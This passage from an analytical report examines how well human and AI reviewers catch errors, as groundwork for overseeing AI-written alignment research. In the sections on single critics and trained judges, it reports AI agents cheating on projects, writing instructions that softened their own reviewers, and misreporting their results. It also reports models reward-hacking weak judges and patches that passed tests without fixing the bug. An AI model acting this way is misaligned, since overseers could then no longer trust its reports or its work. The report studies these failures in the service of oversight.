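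A successful result would be less conclusive than a failed one. A reporter that got 38 of the 40 right would show that it can find goals researchers planted in small models. Researchers could still disagree about whether a large assistant has anything like a single goal, and whether its network represents that goal in a similar way.

The 2021 agenda already proposed training a reporter, so the new part may be the test on models that behave alike. Reviewers should ask for the closest earlier work and look it up themselves, because AI proposals can be less varied than they look. The agent in the first Stanford study wrote 4,000 ideas per topic, but only about 200 were distinct. In the August 2026 study, 98% of the agents' methods for reducing sycophancy trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, building on a published approach. An old idea may still be a good one. When Chen and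 colleagues required more novel methods for two of the failures, results in behavioural audits improved for one and worsened for the other. But if somebody has already tried the idea, reviewers should find out what happened.

The early test would be cheap. If the reporter needs 400 models to learn from and another 40 for the test, and each takes half an hour to train on one processor, training them all would cost $550 at the $2.50 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn use. A month of a researcher's time, at their figure of $119 an hour, would add about $19,000. Nobody can estimate the cost of finding out whether the reporter is right about the large assistant, because nobody knows the assistant's goals and so nobody can check the reporter's answers. A reviewer could reasonably approve the test but reject the agenda as written until its author explains why a reporter that passes should be believed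 about goals that nobody planted.

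## What human reviewers catch in papers and in code

When nobody can test or prove a claim, people usually ask an expert to read the argument for it. The best measurements of how often experts notice mistakes come from medical journals, machine-learning conferences and software projects.

### Errors planted in medical papers

The most direct measure of what reviewers catch is a planted-flaw test, in which researchers add known errors to a paper and count how many each reviewer reports. Godlee et al. (1998) added eight weaknesses to a paper that the BMJ, a general medical journal, was about to publish, and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who replied noticed two on average. Smith (1997), the journal's editor, reported in *Peer review* that nobody found more than five and 16% found none.

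Godlee et al. hid the authors' names from some reviewers and asked some to sign their reports. Neither change affected how many errors reviewers found. But when the names were hidden, the odds that a reviewer recommended rejection were about half as high, a difference that was only just statistically significant.

A larger trial gave similar results. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, sent 607 BMJ reviewers three papers over several months, each with nine major and five minor methodological errors. On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third.

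Between the first and second papers, some of the reviewers attended a workshop or used a self-study package. *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) reported that the two trained groups then found 3.14 and 2.96 major errors, compared with 2.13 for untrained reviewers. Six months later the benefit had disappeared. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, looked at ten studies of reviewer training and concluded only that it may slightly improve error detection.

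Real flaws may be no easier to find than planted ones. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers identified a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of clinical trials.

Reviewers were better at deciding whether to reject a paper than at listing its errors. Untrained reviewers found an average of only 2.13 of the nine major errors in the second paper, but 76% of them recommended rejecting it. One serious error is enough to reject a paper, so reviewers had nine chances to find a reason to reject this one, whereas they would have only one chance with a paper whose only error is a false premise. Some of these reviewers might have rejected the paper even without the errors, so the 76% may partly reflect strict standards.

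Journals use several reviewers so that one can notice what another misses. If three reviewers each have an independent 30% chance of noticing an error, all three will miss it 34% of the time. But reviewers from the same field tend to overlook the same things. Suppose that each reviewer has an independent 60% chance of noticing familiar errors, which make up half the total, and that nobody notices the other half. Each reviewer still finds 30% of the errors on average, but three reviewers now miss 53% of them, and adding more reviewers can't bring that below 50%.

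The BMJ reviewers most often noticed biased randomisation, a fault in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. More than 60% of those who rejected a paper mentioned it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who didn't reject one. The reviewers were worse at noticing errors concerning the study's context.

### Two committees for the same paper

Machine-learning conferences have tested their reviewers by having two committees judge the same papers. Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence ran the first such experiment as chairs of NeurIPS 2014 and revisited it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). The chairs of NeurIPS 2021 repeated it on a larger scale. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes this second experiment, which is the source of Leike's figure of 77% agreement.

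| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected if committees chose at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

Committees agreed on most papers because both rejected most of them. Each committee would have rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. They agreed even less on the best work. In 2021, one committee chose 29 of the duplicated papers for a prominent presentation and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Developers who wanted to build on the few most promising papers could not rely much on such a selection.

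Much of the disagreement was about taste. Cortes and Lawrence estimate that about half of the variation in scores was opinion that other reviewers did not share, after adjusting for some reviewers being more generous than others. In 2021, Beygelzimer and colleagues asked senior reviewers about papers on which the two committees had disagreed. The reviewers called the paper borderline in 48% of responses, stood by their own committee in 45%, and thought the other committee was right in 7%.

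In some cases, though, one committee had found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof, a flaw in the method or very similar earlier work. Of the 302 duplicated papers that at least one committee wanted to accept, the chairs rejected four because the other committee had found what the chairs judged to be a fatal flaw. Four is a low estimate of the number of fatal flaws, because nobody counted those that both committees missed. The review form also allowed for shallow reading, since reviewers could describe themselves as "fairly confident" in their assessment while stating that they had not carefully checked the mathematics.

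Cortes and Lawrence tested how well the 2014 reviewers had judged the papers by comparing their scores with the papers' citation counts seven years later. The scores had no detectable relationship with citations among accepted papers, but higher scores went with more citations among rejected papers. They conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones. However, citations measure a paper's influence, and an influential paper can still be wrong.

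Schaeffer (2026) gives an example of work that was influential but unsound. In 2025 ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, gave an oral presentation, an honour for top papers, to a paper on how language models choose the next word. The paper claimed that its method produced better and more varied text than existing methods. Schaeffer argues that its evaluation was faulty, and that in 2026 ICLR gave an oral to another paper on the same topic with the same mistakes. This is one critic's account, but it illustrates how errors can become correlated, because once reviewers have approved a faulty method, later authors can point to that approval when they use it.

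### AI-written papers and invented references

Papers written entirely by AI can pass this kind of review. *The AI Scientist-v2 (2025)* describes a system that produces complete papers, three of which its developers submitted to a workshop at ICLR 2025. The reviewers knew that some submissions came from an AI but not which ones. One of the AI papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6, which put it in the top 45% of submissions. The developers withdrew it, as planned, but *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research (2026)* says the organisers would in all likelihood have accepted it otherwise.

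A workshop has lower standards than the main conference, and one success in three attempts is a small sample. The test also doesn't show that reviewers missed anything, since the paper may have deserved its scores. Showing that they did requires errors in AI-written work that can be confirmed. Invented references are the easiest to confirm, because it is enough to check whether the cited work exists.

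Esau, Shmatko and colleagues scanned 300 papers under review for *GPTZero finds over 50 new hallucinations in ICLR 2026 submissions* and found 50 with at least one invented or badly wrong reference. Three to five experts had already reviewed each paper, and most of them missed the problem. In one paper with an average rating of 8 out of 10, a reference had the title of a real article but a completely wrong list of authors. GPTZero sells the detection tool it used, so it has an interest in finding many cases.

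The conference's chairs then ran their own search for invented references. According to ICLR (2026), their software raised many false alarms, for instance when authors had translated a foreign title into English, so at least three people looked at every paper it flagged. The chairs rejected every paper with a confirmed invented reference.

Reviewers have accepted other papers with references that were probably invented. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) checked accepted papers and counted a reference only if the cited work doesn't exist or the listed authors are substantially wrong. In 2025, about one in twenty papers at NeurIPS and at USENIX Security, a computer security conference, contained at least two references that were probably invented. A few award-winning papers had them as well.

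An invented reference doesn't make a paper's conclusion false. NeurIPS told Fortune (2026) that authors may have asked a language model to format an incomplete citation. Most reviewers probably never tried to look up references, so an invented one that gets through doesn't show that they are bad at it. Nonexistent articles were rare enough to ignore when humans typed their own bibliographies, and AI systems made them common before reviewers changed their habits.

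Russinovich and colleagues put the cost of automatically checking references in one large scan at about four cents a paper, so conferences can now fix this problem cheaply. The check relies on databases that list nearly all published articles. There is no such database of true premises about future AI systems, so software won't warn a reviewer who has got out of the habit of questioning a certain kind of premise.

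### Asking authors to explain their papers

In August 2026, Nihar Shah, one of the chief editors of *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), tried a check that relied less on reading. TMLR accepts papers based on whether the evidence supports their claims rather than how novel they are. 机器之心's *AI代写论文露馅* (2026), a Chinese press report, describes what happened.

During two weeks in charge of new submissions, Shah informally picked ten papers that the journal was about to reject without review. He told the authors that an editor would like to talk to them before sending the paper to reviewers. One author withdrew the paper, one was too busy, and one made an appointment but never appeared. For the other seven papers, Shah met the authors, who included students, university teachers and independent researchers.

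He first asked about the problem the paper addressed, its notation and the results it claimed, and also about particular formulas, theorems and experimental choices. Only one author could answer everything. Three could explain the general idea but struggled with the technical details. The remaining three had each written their paper alone and couldn't answer even the basic questions. Two of them seemed to understand almost nothing in their papers, and the third couldn't find where the text supported several key results claimed in the abstract.

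Afterwards, two authors who had failed the basic questions sent Shah written answers. He ran them through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, which rated both as 100% AI. In another interview, an author explaining their analysis accidentally described p-hacking, the practice of trying different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result.

The author who answered every question had also made a major error in one of the paper's main conclusions, which Shah found and the author admitted. TMLR rejected all ten papers but let this author resubmit after correcting the error or narrowing the claim.

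All ten papers already looked poor to the editors, so the trial can't show how many TMLR authors understand their work. The trial was also slow, taking Shah 20 to 25 hours for eight papers even with a language model helping him read.

Shah and three colleagues have since tried to automate such interviews in *greCAPTCHA* (Payan, Gyevnár et al., 2026). They had an AI write and grade eight questions about a paper, such as why its authors chose a certain design or when their method would fail. Thirty-one researchers each took the test on one of their own papers and on one they had not written. They averaged 49.7 out of 100 on their own papers and 27.2 on the others. A randomly chosen test on a researcher's own paper has a higher score than a randomly chosen test on someone else's about 90% of the time.

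Individual results were less reliable. Even at a good cut-off, the test would wrongly flag about 20% of real authors. One participant had asked an AI to explain the unfamiliar paper beforehand and still scored only 1.3 on it, compared with 51 on their own paper. Another spent five minutes preparing and scored 50.6 on the unfamiliar paper, nearly matching their 53.1 on their own. Payan and colleagues also stress that a good score shows that authors are able to check their work, not that they did check it or that it is correct.

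Both methods rely on people finding it hard to talk convincingly about a paper they don't understand. An AI system can produce a confident explanation of any paper, sound or not. If a new copy of the model answers with no record of the original work, it can only guess from the finished text why the author chose a method. The two authors who failed in conversation and then emailed AI-written answers show how little a written interview would have revealed.

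Asking an AI questions is still useful when a reader can check the answers. If a reviewer asks where the paper supports the third claim in its abstract, the AI has to name a passage, and the reviewer can read it. Admissions are also useful, like the one Greenblatt got by asking Opus 4.5 directly about his program.

A company can also interview the person who approves the AI's work. An employee who signs an AI-written safety argument should be able to explain which premise it depends on most and what would make that premise false. If the employee can't, the company should assume that nobody has reviewed the argument.

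### Patches that pass the tests

Software reviewers get far more help than readers of an argument, because they can run the program. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied how much human reviewers add beyond automatic tests (METR, 2026). It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which AI agents try to fix real problems in open-source software and an automatic grader tests each patch, or proposed code change.

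Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project, reviewed 296 AI-written patches for three projects. Of these, 265 had passed the tests. METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years before, and didn't tell the maintainers where any patch came from.

The maintainers would have accepted only 68% of the human patches. Similarly, a second NeurIPS committee rejected half of the papers that the first had accepted. Most of the rejected human patches needed only small changes, so METR counted a 68% acceptance rate as a score of 100%. A model whose patches were accepted half as often as the human ones would therefore score 50%. Even with this adjustment in the models' favor, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that had passed the tests.

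The maintainers objected to some patches that worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Other patches solved the problem but broke something else. In the most serious cases, the patch passed every test but didn't fix the reported problem. These serious failures became more visible with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which passed many more tests than its predecessor. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality.

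Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that programmers often write tests with one particular solution in mind, so the tests may reject a different solution that works. METR found little of this in its sample. Maintainers reviewed failed patches for 27 problems and found a valid patch for only one of those problems.

The newest model in the study dates from 2025, and each model had a single attempt, whereas human programmers usually revise a patch after a reviewer complains. METR therefore doesn't conclude that AI agents can't write acceptable patches. For judging research, it matters more that a large share of the work that passed an exact, automatic check was still not good enough for the people who would have to use it. The same was true of most of the technically correct Erdős solutions in Feng and colleagues' study.

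The check is much stronger when an AI rewrites an existing program, for instance in a different programming language, because the old program supplies the right answer for any input. Engineers can run both versions on millions of inputs and look into every difference, and the AI can correct its code until the differences disappear. The engineers must also check that the new code is running, which it wasn't in Greenblatt's program.

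Under these conditions, an AI system can rewrite a very large program well even if no human reads most of the code. That is only weak evidence that it would do conceptual research well, because conceptual research has no old program to compare the results with. If researchers already had a reliable way to tell whether a superhuman system will accept correction, they wouldn't need a new argument about it.

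### More papers and less careful reading

The reviewers in these studies had a limited number of papers or patches to review. AI systems are now increasing the number of submissions. According to 机器之心, submissions to TMLR tripled in a year, and submissions by a single author rose thirteenfold. The journal rejected about 6% of papers without review in 2023 and now rejects about 53%. ICLR 2026 received 19,525 valid submissions, for which 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, or just over four per reviewer.

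NeurIPS has a separate track for position papers, which argue for a view and so resemble conceptual research more than most NeurIPS papers do. Its 2026 rules required position papers to be substantially written by humans. After running a detector on the submissions, NeurIPS decided to reject 178 of them, or 18.4%, and to request evidence of substantial human involvement for another 123. Detectors are imprecise. 机器之心 notes that changing one setting reduced the share of papers rated at least 90% AI-written from 42.7% to 12.7%.

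More submissions don't necessarily mean worse reviews. NeurIPS grew from 1,678 submissions in 2014 to 9,122 in 2021, and its committees disagreed about as often as before. The number of reviewers also grew, because most of the additional papers had additional human authors who could review. But an AI system that writes a thousand papers adds no human reviewers. Shah raises the related concern that authors who don't understand their own papers are unlikely to be good at reviewing other people's, which journals often ask them to do.

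Reviewers who run out of time may become more lenient. In the 2014 data, Cortes and Lawrence found that reviews submitted after the deadline were shorter, gave higher scores and expressed less confidence. Late reviewers may differ from punctual ones in other ways, so haste may not be the cause. If it is, a growing backlog would delay good papers and also let more bad ones through.

Busy reviewers may also hand some of the work to AI, which risks automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. The experiment by Palod and colleagues gave a weak hint of this, since people accepted slightly more wrong answers when an AI argued for them.

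The evidence from peer review is less direct. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that ICML, another large machine-learning conference, rejected 497 papers because 398 reviewers connected with them had broken its rules on using AI. This shows that some reviewers used AI for work they had agreed to do themselves, but not whether their verdicts became worse. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) points out that AI-written reviews are more likely to be positive, so authors have little reason to complain about them.

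One researcher in the study by Payan and colleagues suspected that the unfamiliar paper, which was close to their own field, had significant flaws. After the AI grader scored their answers about the paper 8.4 out of 100, the researcher asked, "Am I misunderstanding my field?" and hesitated to trust the suspicion. The grader had assessed only the answers, not whether the paper was right.

### Which figures fit conceptual research

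The BMJ tests are the best substitute for a direct measurement, because the researchers knew what was wrong with the papers. These tests suggest that a single reviewer finds a quarter to a third of major errors. The NeurIPS experiments mainly measured disagreement, which includes differences in taste, and the invented references mostly show what reviewers don't look up. METR's figure of roughly one half is more relevant to AI-written theorems, which can also pass an exact check and still be useless.

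Reviewers of conceptual research probably catch less than a quarter of the errors. Researchers who plant errors have to choose ones that other experts will agree are errors, or they couldn't count who found them. Experts may still disagree about a conceptual error after someone points it out, as Cooper's raters did about the objection to forced relocation. The BMJ reviewers did best on biased randomisation, which anyone who reviews clinical trials knows to look for. They did worse on the context of the study, and whether an argument fits its context is often the main question in conceptual alignment research. Training on human approval may also leave AI-written papers with errors that are harder to notice than planted ones.

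Software maintainers also have the advantage that bad code eventually fails in use. If they accept a faulty patch, users will probably report the fault, and the maintainers can learn what to look for next time. A reviewer who approves a faulty argument about superintelligence may not learn of the fault until a company has acted on the argument.

However, the BMJ reviewers were ordinary journal reviewers handling a routine request. A safety team could give three experts a month with one important argument, tell them it contains a serious mistake, and pay them for finding it. They would surely find more than a reviewer who reads a paper once, but none of these studies shows how much more. A company could find out by planting errors in arguments written by its own AI and counting how many its reviewers report. The result would still cover only the kinds of error that its staff knew how to plant.

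## Using AI systems as reviewers

AI reviewers are cheap enough to keep up with AI authors. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) puts the average cost of an AI review of a paper at 5.8 cents, so ten reviews each of fifty papers would cost about $29. But the reviewer may be a copy of the author, or a model trained in much the same way, and so miss the same mistakes.

People can ask one model to criticise the research, train a model to rate it, split the question into parts that are easier to judge, or have two models argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. All of these methods work better if models are good at judging arguments, and researchers have begun to measure how good they are.

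### How well models judge arguments

Cooper and colleagues combine three tests in their Conceptual Reasoning Index, on which random guessing scores 0.

| Test | What it measures | Weight | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMCA | Agreement with experts' ratings of critiques | 60% | 85 |
| ACCoRD | Consistency of a model's probabilities and preferences | 20% | 100 |
| DTBench | Correct answers to questions in decision theory | 20% | 100 |

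LMCA is the dataset of rated critiques from Cooper's group. Since noise in the ratings limits LMCA scores to about 85, the ceiling for the whole index is

0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91.

On August 10, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6 (±2.1). Scores have risen in a roughly straight line since late 2024 and show no sign of levelling off. Cooper and colleagues loosely expect models to start reaching the LMCA ceiling around August 2027.

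ACCoRD asks separate copies of a model related questions and checks whether their answers are consistent. If one copy gives claim A a probability of 30%, another shouldn't give a probability of 40% to A and B both being true. Inconsistent answers show that something is wrong, but a model can be perfectly consistent and still be wrong, as it could be if it were certain that every AI system is safe.

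DTBench contains questions about how an agent should reason when others can predict its choices, or when it is dealing with copies of itself. Epoch AI reports that Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of them correctly, while guessing would get 40%. But these questions have definite answers, unlike most questions in conceptual alignment research.

LMCA is therefore the most relevant of the three, though it is still easier than reviewing a paper. The model only has to rate a critique that somebody has already written, so it doesn't have to find the flaw itself, as a reviewer would.

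### A single critic

The simplest method is to give a model the work and ask what is wrong with it. The author or another model then fixes the problems, and the first model reviews the revised version.

Drucker and Mahowald tested this loop on definitions of everyday words. One copy of a model looked for a counterexample to a definition, another copy rewrote the definition to deal with it, and they repeated the process. One definition of a game was "an activity done for fun". The first copy described a stressed professional poker player who doesn't enjoy playing. All five human raters accepted this counterexample, and so did Claude Opus 4.5, which the researchers used as a judge.

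However, Opus was much more lenient than the human raters, accepting 60% of the same 60 counterexamples while they accepted 32% on average. In 96 of the 108 disagreements between Opus and an individual rater, Opus had accepted a counterexample that the human rejected. One counterexample relied on children's make-believe being a game even when it has no rules. Four of the five humans said such play isn't a game, but Opus accepted the counterexample, partly by appealing to the authority of developmental psychologists and game theorists.

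A critic that raises bad objections can make the work worse if the judge accepts them. In 50-round chains with models from three developers, the models mostly responded to counterexamples by listing exceptions, and the average definition grew from 11 words to 95. Opus's ratings of the definitions' accuracy rose slightly in the first two rounds and then stopped rising. The share of counterexamples it considered valid fell from 48% to 9%, and the true shares were probably lower because Opus was generous.

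An AI-written safety argument could develop the same problem. After fifty rounds of criticism, it would have a reply to every objection, most of which didn't need an answer, and a human reader would find it harder to follow than the original. The long chains used old models, so newer systems may do better. Drucker and Mahowald also didn't have people play under the same conditions, so their results can't show whether humans would improve the definitions more. For now, it seems sensible to stop after a few rounds and have a person decide which objections justify revising the argument.

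Definitions of everyday words at least give the critic nothing misleading to read. Research papers and project reports come with the author's account of what the work achieved. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research often used separate copies of a model to review his AI agents' projects. When he told the reviewer to be critical and not to trust existing write-ups, it gave a reasonable picture of fairly straightforward work. On harder projects he kept running into problems:

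- When the agent doing the work started its own reviewer, it sometimes wrote instructions that led to a much less critical review.
- Some write-ups convinced reviewers that the agent had achieved something it hadn't. This occasionally happened even when Greenblatt had told the reviewer to look for exactly that kind of cheating.
- Reviewers were much more likely to miss cheating if nobody had told them what kind to look for.
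- Reviewers' opinions of a project could be surprisingly poor guides to how much the agent had really done, partly because agents that cheated got less done but made it look better.

Agents also gave reviewers excuses, such as calling a missing part "future work", and AI reviewers often accepted them. Greenblatt thinks the reviewers are gullible and the agents' reports are misleading. This combination would be especially harmful if a company ran an agent a hundred times and kept the result its AI reviewer rated highest, because the company might be selecting for cheating.

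### What AI reviewers catch in scientific papers

Researchers have studied AI reviewers most closely in ordinary peer review, with some very good results. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) compared AI reviews with human reviews that were written by well-paid experts and that editors and authors had judged unusually good. The AI reviews were better on every measure King and Worthington could construct.

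For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. They judged whether each criticism was correct, whether it mattered and whether the reviewer had supported it. On a score combining all three, GPT-5.2 got 60.0%, compared with 48.2% for the best human reviewer of each paper. No human had raised about a quarter of the points the AI reviewers made.

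The AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms per paper, while the human reviews contained almost nine on average, so the AI reviewers may have scored better partly by leaving out weaker points. They also made more incorrect criticisms than the best human reviewers. They often didn't know the conventions of a subfield, lost track of long papers with many files, or exaggerated minor problems.

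A review can make several good points and still miss a serious error. Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, added one serious flaw in method or statistics to each of 200 articles from leading journals. Depending on the model, AI reviewers found between 17.0% and 60.5% of the flaws. Human reviewers for the BMJ found a quarter to a third of the flaws they were tested on, but those flaws were different, so the figures don't show whether AI or human reviewers are better.

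Hamroun also had the models review the original articles, which had all passed review at journals such as *Nature* and *Science*. One model recommended major revision or rejection for 17.5% of them, and another did so for all of them. A reviewer that objects to every paper will object to the bad ones too, but an editor can't use its objections to tell them from the good ones.

AI reviewers are also inconsistent from one reading to the next. *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026) reports on a University of Auckland study in which models reviewed 200 papers ten times each. The most consistent model, GPT-6-Sol, gave the same score all ten times to only 56.5% of the papers, though its scores rarely differed by more than a point. *Into the Unknown* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra gave 86.5% of research submissions the same overall grade across four attempts, while Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 57.7%.

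However, a reviewer can easily be consistent if it doesn't distinguish good papers from bad ones. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, a reviewer called Jev changed its rating on a second reading only 5% of the time, but it also rated 99% of the 150 papers as worth accepting, if only weakly. By comparison, ICLR accepted 27.4% of its valid submissions in 2026.

It may help to ask models how a paper compares with others instead of asking for a score. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) tested how well models separated papers that ICLR 2026 had accepted from ones it had rejected. GPT-6 Astra's ordinary ratings put the accepted paper above the rejected one 51% of the time, which is about chance. Its accuracy rose to 72% when it placed papers on a percentile scale. On another set of 99 papers, Claude Opus 5.5's percentiles agreed better with the average of two human reviewers than a third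 human's rating did (a correlation of 0.44 against 0.23), but with so few papers the difference could be due to chance. These tests also only measure agreement with human reviewers, who may have missed the same flaws the models did.

Authors can raise an AI reviewer's score without doing better research. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) gave a model a paper and an AI review of it and asked for a rewrite, a process they call "paper laundering". The rewrites raised AI review scores by 0.45 points on average. In *Review Arcade*, Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026) note that the rewrite instructions allowed real changes as well as cosmetic ones. They tested prompts ranging from one that allowed only superficial edits to one that encouraged the model to get the paper accepted at any cost, even by inventing results. After up to ten rounds,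 scores rose significantly for 35% of papers in the most favourable case. Their models often had little effect, but an author can run the loop for a few dollars and submit only the versions that score higher.

### Training a judge

If general-purpose models rate weak arguments too highly, developers can train one to judge them better. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes an August 2026 attempt to do this using the experts' LMCA ratings. The researchers trained Qwen 3.6-27B, a fairly small open model, to predict an expert's rating of a critique as a single digit from 0 to 9, then tested it on critiques it had not seen.

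Before training, this model gave 29% of the worthless AI-written critiques a score of 0.9 or more. After training, it gave no worthless critique a score that high, whoever wrote it. Overall, training closed about half of the gap between the small model and Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger judge. A longer run on part of the data roughly halved the original error, so more training would probably have helped.

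The judge might have learned only that certain phrases are typical of bad AI writing. To check, the researchers had the critiques reworded, and the trained judge remained better than the untrained one. Results on Mandarin translations were mixed, although the longer run did well on them too. The judge could still be relying on something superficial that survives rewording, such as how many points a critique makes.

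A natural next step is to use the judge to train other models, rewarding them for arguments it rates highly. The researchers expect "reward hacking to be a major challenge", because there are probably many ways to get a high rating without reasoning better. Suppose the judge gives a top score to one worthless argument in 500. Somebody who uses it to check 50 worthless arguments has only about a 10% chance of being fooled at least once. A training run that generates 100,000 worthless arguments will reward the model for about 200 of them. The model then learns to write more arguments like those 200, so the judge's error rate in the original test no longer applies.

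In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge of whether its answers were right. The researchers knew the correct answers but didn't use them in training. The model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. Without an answer key, the researchers would have seen only the rising reward, which is all that a developer training a model on conceptual arguments would see.

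A trained judge is most useful when the AI system that wrote the research hasn't been trained against it. A company could use one judge in training and keep another, trained on different experts' ratings, to check the results. The second judge would still have any blind spots that both groups of experts share.

### Splitting a question into parts

A reviewer who can't judge a whole argument may be able to judge its parts. For example, an AI system might submit a 200-page case that the next model won't scheme. A person or another AI breaks the case into smaller questions, such as whether an experiment ran as described, whether its test can detect scheming, and whether the results carry over to a larger model. AI assistants can break these down further until people can answer each one. The answers then combine into a verdict on the whole case. Recursive reward modelling and iterated amplification,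 two proposals for scalable oversight, work roughly like this.

Bowkis and colleagues object that some of the parts will be as fuzzy as the whole. Existing proposals assume that one person can answer each part clearly and correctly. Whether an experiment ran as described does have a clear answer, and an AI can check the logs for it. But if the experiment used a small model that researchers had deliberately trained to scheme, somebody has to decide how much it reveals about a large model that might have learned to scheme by itself. Experts may disagree about this as much as they did about the original case.

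Combining the answers can also go wrong. If a case needs ten answers to be right, and each has an independent 95% chance of being right, the case has only about a 60% chance of holding. In practice, the answers are uncertain estimates that often depend on the same assumptions, and Bowkis and colleagues say that current methods have no good way to combine them.

Defenders of the approach can reply that splitting still helps if the parts are hard but easier than the whole, and Bowkis and colleagues agree. Splitting also shows people where they disagree. Two reviewers who give the 200-page case 30% and 90% may find that they agree on nine of the ten parts and need to discuss only the tenth. As Bowkis and colleagues say, it is an open question how often the parts of alignment questions are easier than the whole. Researchers could start to answer it by giving non-experts questions that experts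 can already settle, some whole and some in parts.

### Debate between two models

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue for opposite answers while a person judges. Suppose one system defends a thousand-step argument that a new model is safe. Its opponent says which half contains a mistake, then which half of that half, and so on. After ten rounds one step is left, and the judge only has to check that step.

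*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) summarises the mathematical version of debate. With a single adviser, the judge can confirm answers that come with a short proof. If two debaters can answer each other over many rounds, the same judge can in principle settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Mathematicians believe this class is far larger than the class of problems whose answers have short proofs. The debate result assumes that the debaters play perfectly and the judge makes no mistakes. Proponents hope that in real debates a lie is harder to defend than to expose.

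Evidence on whether debate helps real judges is mixed. Debate helped in experiments where the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't, because each side could quote passages the other had left out. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026) surveys this work and reports that when judges had the same information as the debaters, debate didn't consistently beat letting them answer alone. Conceptual alignment research is usually more like the second case, since the judge can read the whole argument.

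Carro and colleagues ran new experiments with 507 human judges, in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated technologies most people know little about. One debate was about whether US policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only paid for early research. Each side had three turns of up to 100 words. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the technology.

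Judges chose the right answer 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% afterwards. When a single AI adviser argued for an answer that might be right or wrong, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which could easily be chance. Debate therefore corrected some false beliefs, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The best results came from having several judges vote after the debate and giving more weight to confident ones, which raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Having the judges discuss the debate with one another didn't help.

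Weaker AI judges gained less from the debate. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop could be due to chance. A company that replaced the human judge with a small model to save money could lose the benefit of the debate.

Human judges have weaknesses that a debater could exploit. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues had 369 people each read an AI debate about who had committed the crime in a detective story. In most debates, one side used a rhetorical trick such as padding, jargon or a logical fallacy. Tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers used only tricks that had changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so a typical trick may be less effective.

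People also identified the culprit more often when the side accusing the culprit spoke first (63%) than when it spoke second (41%). Those who cited physical evidence to explain their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Liu and colleagues therefore suggest giving judges a checklist that makes them look at the evidence for each claim, but they haven't tested one.

Liu's debaters used tricks because the researchers told them to, whereas Kenton and colleagues' experiment shows what debaters learn when training simply rewards them for winning. The experiment added a critic to the training described above. After the Gemini model wrote a solution, a second copy argued that it was wrong, and the weaker judge read both. In early runs the critic learned to write longer and longer objections and won almost every time. The researchers then penalised critiques above a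 word limit, and limits of up to 150 words kept the problem from coming back.

Debate worked when the critic was limited to 150 words. The best accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.7%, or 45% of the way to the 77.3% that the model reached when the researchers trained it on the correct answers. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak, whereas without the critic it fell as training went on. This is probably the best evidence for debate, because the debaters were training against the judge the whole time. But the critic was explaining flaws in mathematical solutions, and a flaw in a long argument about future AI may take more than 150 words to explain. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the limit can prevent a critic from making a complicated point.

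Irving, who helped invent debate, also co-wrote the paper by Bowkis and colleagues, and their objection applies here too. A debate about a thousand-step proof ends with a step that is right or wrong, but a debate about a safety case may end with the question of how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a large one, which leaves the judge with the same difficult judgement as before. The reply is again that a judge who has heard the best case on both sides of one narrow question is in a better position than someone reading 200 pages alone, even if the judge still sometimes gets it wrong.

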